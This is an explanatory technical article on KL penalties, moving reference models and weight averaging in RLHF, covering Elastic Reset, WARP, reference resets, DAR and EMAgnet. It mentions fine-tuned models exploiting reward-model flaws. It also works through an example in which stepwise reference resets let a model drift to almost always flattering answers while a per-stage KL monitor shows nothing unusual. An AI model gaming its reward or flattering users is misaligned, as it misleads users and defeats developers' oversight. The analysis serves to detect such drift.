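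Developers can narrow down β without retraining by mixing the logits of the reference and tuned models during generation, as *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) does. Liu and colleagues did the same to test the β/α identity. Both models must stay in memory and run for every token, so the mixture is better suited to finding a good β than to everyday use, unless the developer can afford to serve two models.

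Sometimes access to the model determines which method can be used, whatever each would cost. If someone else has already trained the model, only merging is possible. But a customer who fine-tunes a closed model through a company's service usually can't merge it, because the company keeps the weights.

### Elastic Reset

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, periodically replaced a model's weights with an average of its past weights. The method works as follows:

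1. Save the initial weights θ0 and start a running average θ_avg at θ0.
2. After each training step, set θ_avg to d · θ_avg + (1 − d) · θ, where d is 0.99 or 0.995.
3. Every n steps, replace the model's weights θ with θ_avg.
4. Set θ_avg back to θ0 and continue training.

When the software resets the model during PPO, it keeps the separate network that predicts rewards, which helps the model recover. The running average can stay in ordinary memory because it never has to process text.

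The largest test used LoRA to train LLaMA-7B to answer technical questions. Both versions in the table had a KL penalty with β = 0.02. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Model | Gain in reward | Perplexity on the question data | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 4.43 | 11.0% |
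| PPO | 0.81 | 4.62 | 7.8% |
| PPO with Elastic Reset | 0.96 | 4.57 | 11.0% |

Elastic Reset improved the reward and avoided the loss in programming ability. But that loss was only about five of the 164 problems, and each score comes from a single training run. In a smaller experiment, where GPT-2 completed film reviews, resets without a KL penalty matched the best results of PPO with a penalty, and combining resets with the penalty worked best.

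Noukhovitch and colleagues also trained two small models to translate French into German through English. Only the German translations earned a reward, so the English could drift. The final English score was 36.3 with resets and 30.8 with a KL penalty, while the German scores were almost equal (32.9 and 33.2). But this penalty compared the English with a separate, simpler language model instead of the original translator, so it was not the usual KL penalty.

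It is unclear how far the resets move a model towards its base. In the translation experiment, d was 0.99 and resets were 23,000 steps apart. If the software updated the average at every step, the initial weights would make up only 0.99^23,000 of it, which is practically zero. The average would mostly cover the last few hundred steps, so much of the benefit may have come from smoothing out recent noise.

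### WARP

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, combined a KL penalty with three kinds of weight averaging in RLHF. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Start two reinforcement-learning runs from the same SFT model, with the prompts in different orders. In each run, apply a KL penalty with β = 0.1, using a moving average of that run's own weights as the reference. After every training step, the average moves 1% of the way towards the current weights.
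2. Merge the two trained models by spherical averaging of their weight changes, one layer at a time.
3. Merge the result with the model that started the round, using α = 0.3.
4. Use this model to start another round. After the last round, merge the model from step 2 with the original SFT model at several values of α, and choose one.

Spherical averaging matters more here than when merging a model with its base, because the weight changes of the two runs are almost at right angles. If both changes have length 1, their straight average has length 0.71, while their spherical average has length 1. Both averages point in the same direction, so merging the spherical average with the base at α = 0.3 gives the same model as merging the straight average at α = 0.42. The higher reward that Ramé and colleagues found with spherical averaging may therefore come only from taking a larger step.

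In tests on Gemma 7B with a fixed reference, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01. Without a penalty, the KL reached 200 within about 1,000 steps, and the run was stopped there. The moving reference allowed higher rewards than the fixed one at either β, though at low KL the fixed reference with β = 0.01 did just as well.

Merging back towards the initial model gave higher rewards than the training checkpoints at the same KL. This is evidence for merging over early stopping in RLHF, but the rewards are the reward model's own scores, which can rise because the fine-tuned model exploits the reward model's flaws. The merged models also combined two training runs, whereas each checkpoint came from one.

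Ramé and colleagues compared their models' answers with those of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, on a preference scale from −1.5 to 1.5. One run with a moving reference scored 0.07. WARP scored 0.13 after one round, 0.18 after three and 0.17 after five. Three rounds took 46,000 training steps, about five times the 9,000 in a normal run, so extra training may explain part of the gain.

After three rounds of WARP, the model also scored 66.8% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 55.6% for Google's released Gemma 7B 1.1. But WARP did not start from Gemma 7B 1.1, so the comparison does not show how much the model forgot. Ramé and colleagues mainly used KL from the SFT model as a proxy for forgetting, but divergence on the training prompts is an imperfect measure of it.

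A simpler combination is to average two SFT models before reinforcement learning and use the result as the reference. *Model Soup for Better RLHF* reports that this consistently beat standard PPO with Llama-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. Because the averaged reference stays fixed during training, the penalty still limits the total divergence from it.

### Reference resets and a weaker penalty

Reference resets, which ProRL used to keep long training runs going, replace the reference with a copy of the current model at intervals. In theory, they have the same effect as lowering β. If each stage of training reaches its optimum, then

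π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) = π₀ · exp(2r/β)

and after i stages the model is the optimum for a penalty of strength β/i towards the original model. Five stages at β = 0.1 should therefore give the same model as one long run at β = 0.02. This is the β/α identity with α = i, reached by training instead of mixing.

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether the two are equivalent in practice. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a larger reward model in place of human judges. The table shows how often the reward model scored the trained model's summary higher than a reference summary.

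| Model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets greatly improved three of the four models. On Pythia 1B, no fixed β worked as well as resets, and neither did lowering β when the reward stopped rising. The result must therefore depend on the path training takes as well as the optimum it is heading for.

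Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets help the model settle where the reward model is more accurate. After each reset, the gradient grew and then shrank once the reward had levelled off. As it shrank, small changes to the weights affected the reward less, and the reward model agreed better with the judge. Their mathematical argument for this link assumes continuous actions, but a language model produces discrete tokens, so the measurements are stronger evidence.

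Resets showed no consistent advantage over a fixed reference on a more general test of following instructions. Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons when trained with resets, and 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% when trained with a tuned KL penalty and a fixed reference. Resets also require many more training steps.

On the same test, penalising the size of the gradient directly did better than either method, with win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. This penalty needs no reference model. It raised the time per weight update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, which is still a tiny fraction of the time generation takes. However, it does not limit how far the model moves from its base, and Ackermann and colleagues focused on the trained tasks, so these results provide little evidence about forgetting.

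### How small steps add up

A penalty with a moving reference limits how far the model moves in each stage of training, but not its total distance from the base model. Suppose 1% of the base model's answers are flattering, and a flawed reward model gives flattering answers one extra point. At β = 1, each stage multiplies the odds of flattery by 2.7. The table assumes that every stage reaches its optimum and then resets the reference.

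| Stages completed | Flattering answers | KL from the previous stage | KL from the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.12 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 99.6% | less than 0.01 | 4.56 |

With a fixed reference, the share of flattering answers would stay at 2.7% however long training continued. With resets, no stage diverges from the one before by more than about 0.12 nats, yet almost every answer ends up flattering. A developer who monitored only the KL in the penalty would see nothing unusual. To detect the change, they would have to keep the original model and periodically measure divergence from it.

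A moving average has the same weakness, because it moves with the model as training changes it. WARP partly makes up for this by merging. Step 3 shrinks the change made in each round, and the final merge lets the developer choose how far the result is from the original SFT model.

### Keeping the initial model in the reference

A less drastic option is to penalise divergence from both the initial model π₀ and the current one, π_t. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, call their version DAR. If s is the initial model's share, the penalty is

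β · [ s · KL(π, π₀) + (1 − s) · KL(π, π_t) ]

Using two KL penalties, one towards π₀ with coefficient s and one towards π_t with coefficient 1−s, is equivalent to using a single KL penalty towards a blend of the two models, π₀^s · π_t^(1−s), rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. The blend combines the models' output probabilities rather than their weights, so it doesn't require a merged network.

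Each training step of DAR has four parts:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Subtract the average reward for that prompt from each answer's reward, then rescale the results across the batch. Call the result A.
3. Give each answer the weight (π₀/π_t)^s · exp(A/β), up to a maximum.
4. Train on the answers as in SFT, but multiply each answer's loss by its weight.

The factor (π₀/π_t)^s gives answers less weight the more likely they have become since training began. For example, if an answer is now 100 times as likely as under the initial model, the factor reduces its weight by 37% when s = 0.1.

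Including the initial model restores a limit on the total distance. Suppose each step reaches its optimum and the software does not rescale the rewards. If log π_t equals log π₀ + c · r, apart from a constant, one step changes c to

(1 − s) · c + 1/β

This settles at c = 1/(sβ), the optimum for a fixed reference with a penalty of strength sβ. That limit can still allow a large drift from the base. In the flattery example, s = 0.1 eventually gives 99.6% flattering answers, the same as ten resets, while s = 0.5 would level off at 7%. In practice, rescaling the rewards and capping the weights would change these figures.

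If s is zero, c grows without limit. In the experiments by He and colleagues, training with s = 0 produced needlessly long answers, 8% of which never reached an end marker. Lowering s had improved performance until s reached zero, so even a small pull towards the initial model was useful.

One comparison of DAR with other methods trained Qwen2-7B on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, with a larger model scoring the answers. On average, GPT-4 Turbo rated DAR's answers above the initial model's 92.4% of the time, compared with 85.2% for GRPO and 78.8% for PPO. Most of the advantage over GRPO came from summarisation (98.3% against 83.0%), and the two were practically equal on harmlessness.

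DAR also replaces the usual reinforcement-learning update with weighted SFT, so these results don't isolate the effect of the blended reference. A separate experiment on helpfulness comes closer to isolating it, because it changed ordinary PPO only by adding the second KL penalty. This raised the win rate over the initial model from 80.9% to 90.4%.

DAR's trade-off curves are less convincing because the DAR paper plots the method's reward against the blended KL, which mostly measures distance from the current model, but plots the other methods' rewards against KL from the initial model. DAR could therefore appear to stay closer to the initial model than it did. The paper's main tests also measured answer quality more than the loss of unrelated abilities.

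### Moving references in games

Losing the limit on total distance does no harm when there is no base model to preserve. In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) trained networks from random weights to play two-player games such as simplified poker and variants of rock-paper-scissors. Each network learned by playing against itself. Such training can go in circles, with the network switching to paper to beat rock, then to scissors to beat paper, then back to rock.

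A common remedy is to reward randomness, which amounts to using a reference that gives every action equal probability. But this also encourages moves that are always bad. EMAgnet instead adds a forward KL penalty towards a reference network whose weights are a moving average of the trained network's, updated after each round of training. As the trained network stops making bad moves, the reference gradually gives them less probability too, while still preserving a mixture of recent strategies.

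Maidment and colleagues measured exploitability, or how much an ideal opponent could gain against the network. EMAgnet matched or beat the usual remedy in standard games and did better in games with many bad moves. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where players had to cross a grid to make each choice, EMAgnet reached a good strategy within 2 million steps. One version of the usual remedy took about 7 million steps to start improving, and the other never did well. The averaged network was often harder to exploit than the latest one, so averaging improved the final player as well as the training.

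These results support moving references as a way to stabilise training, but they are not evidence that moving references prevent forgetting. The distinction also matters for language models, because some developers use a KL penalty mainly for stability. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, kept the penalty for this reason. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two other open models, left it out so that training could move the model further from its base.
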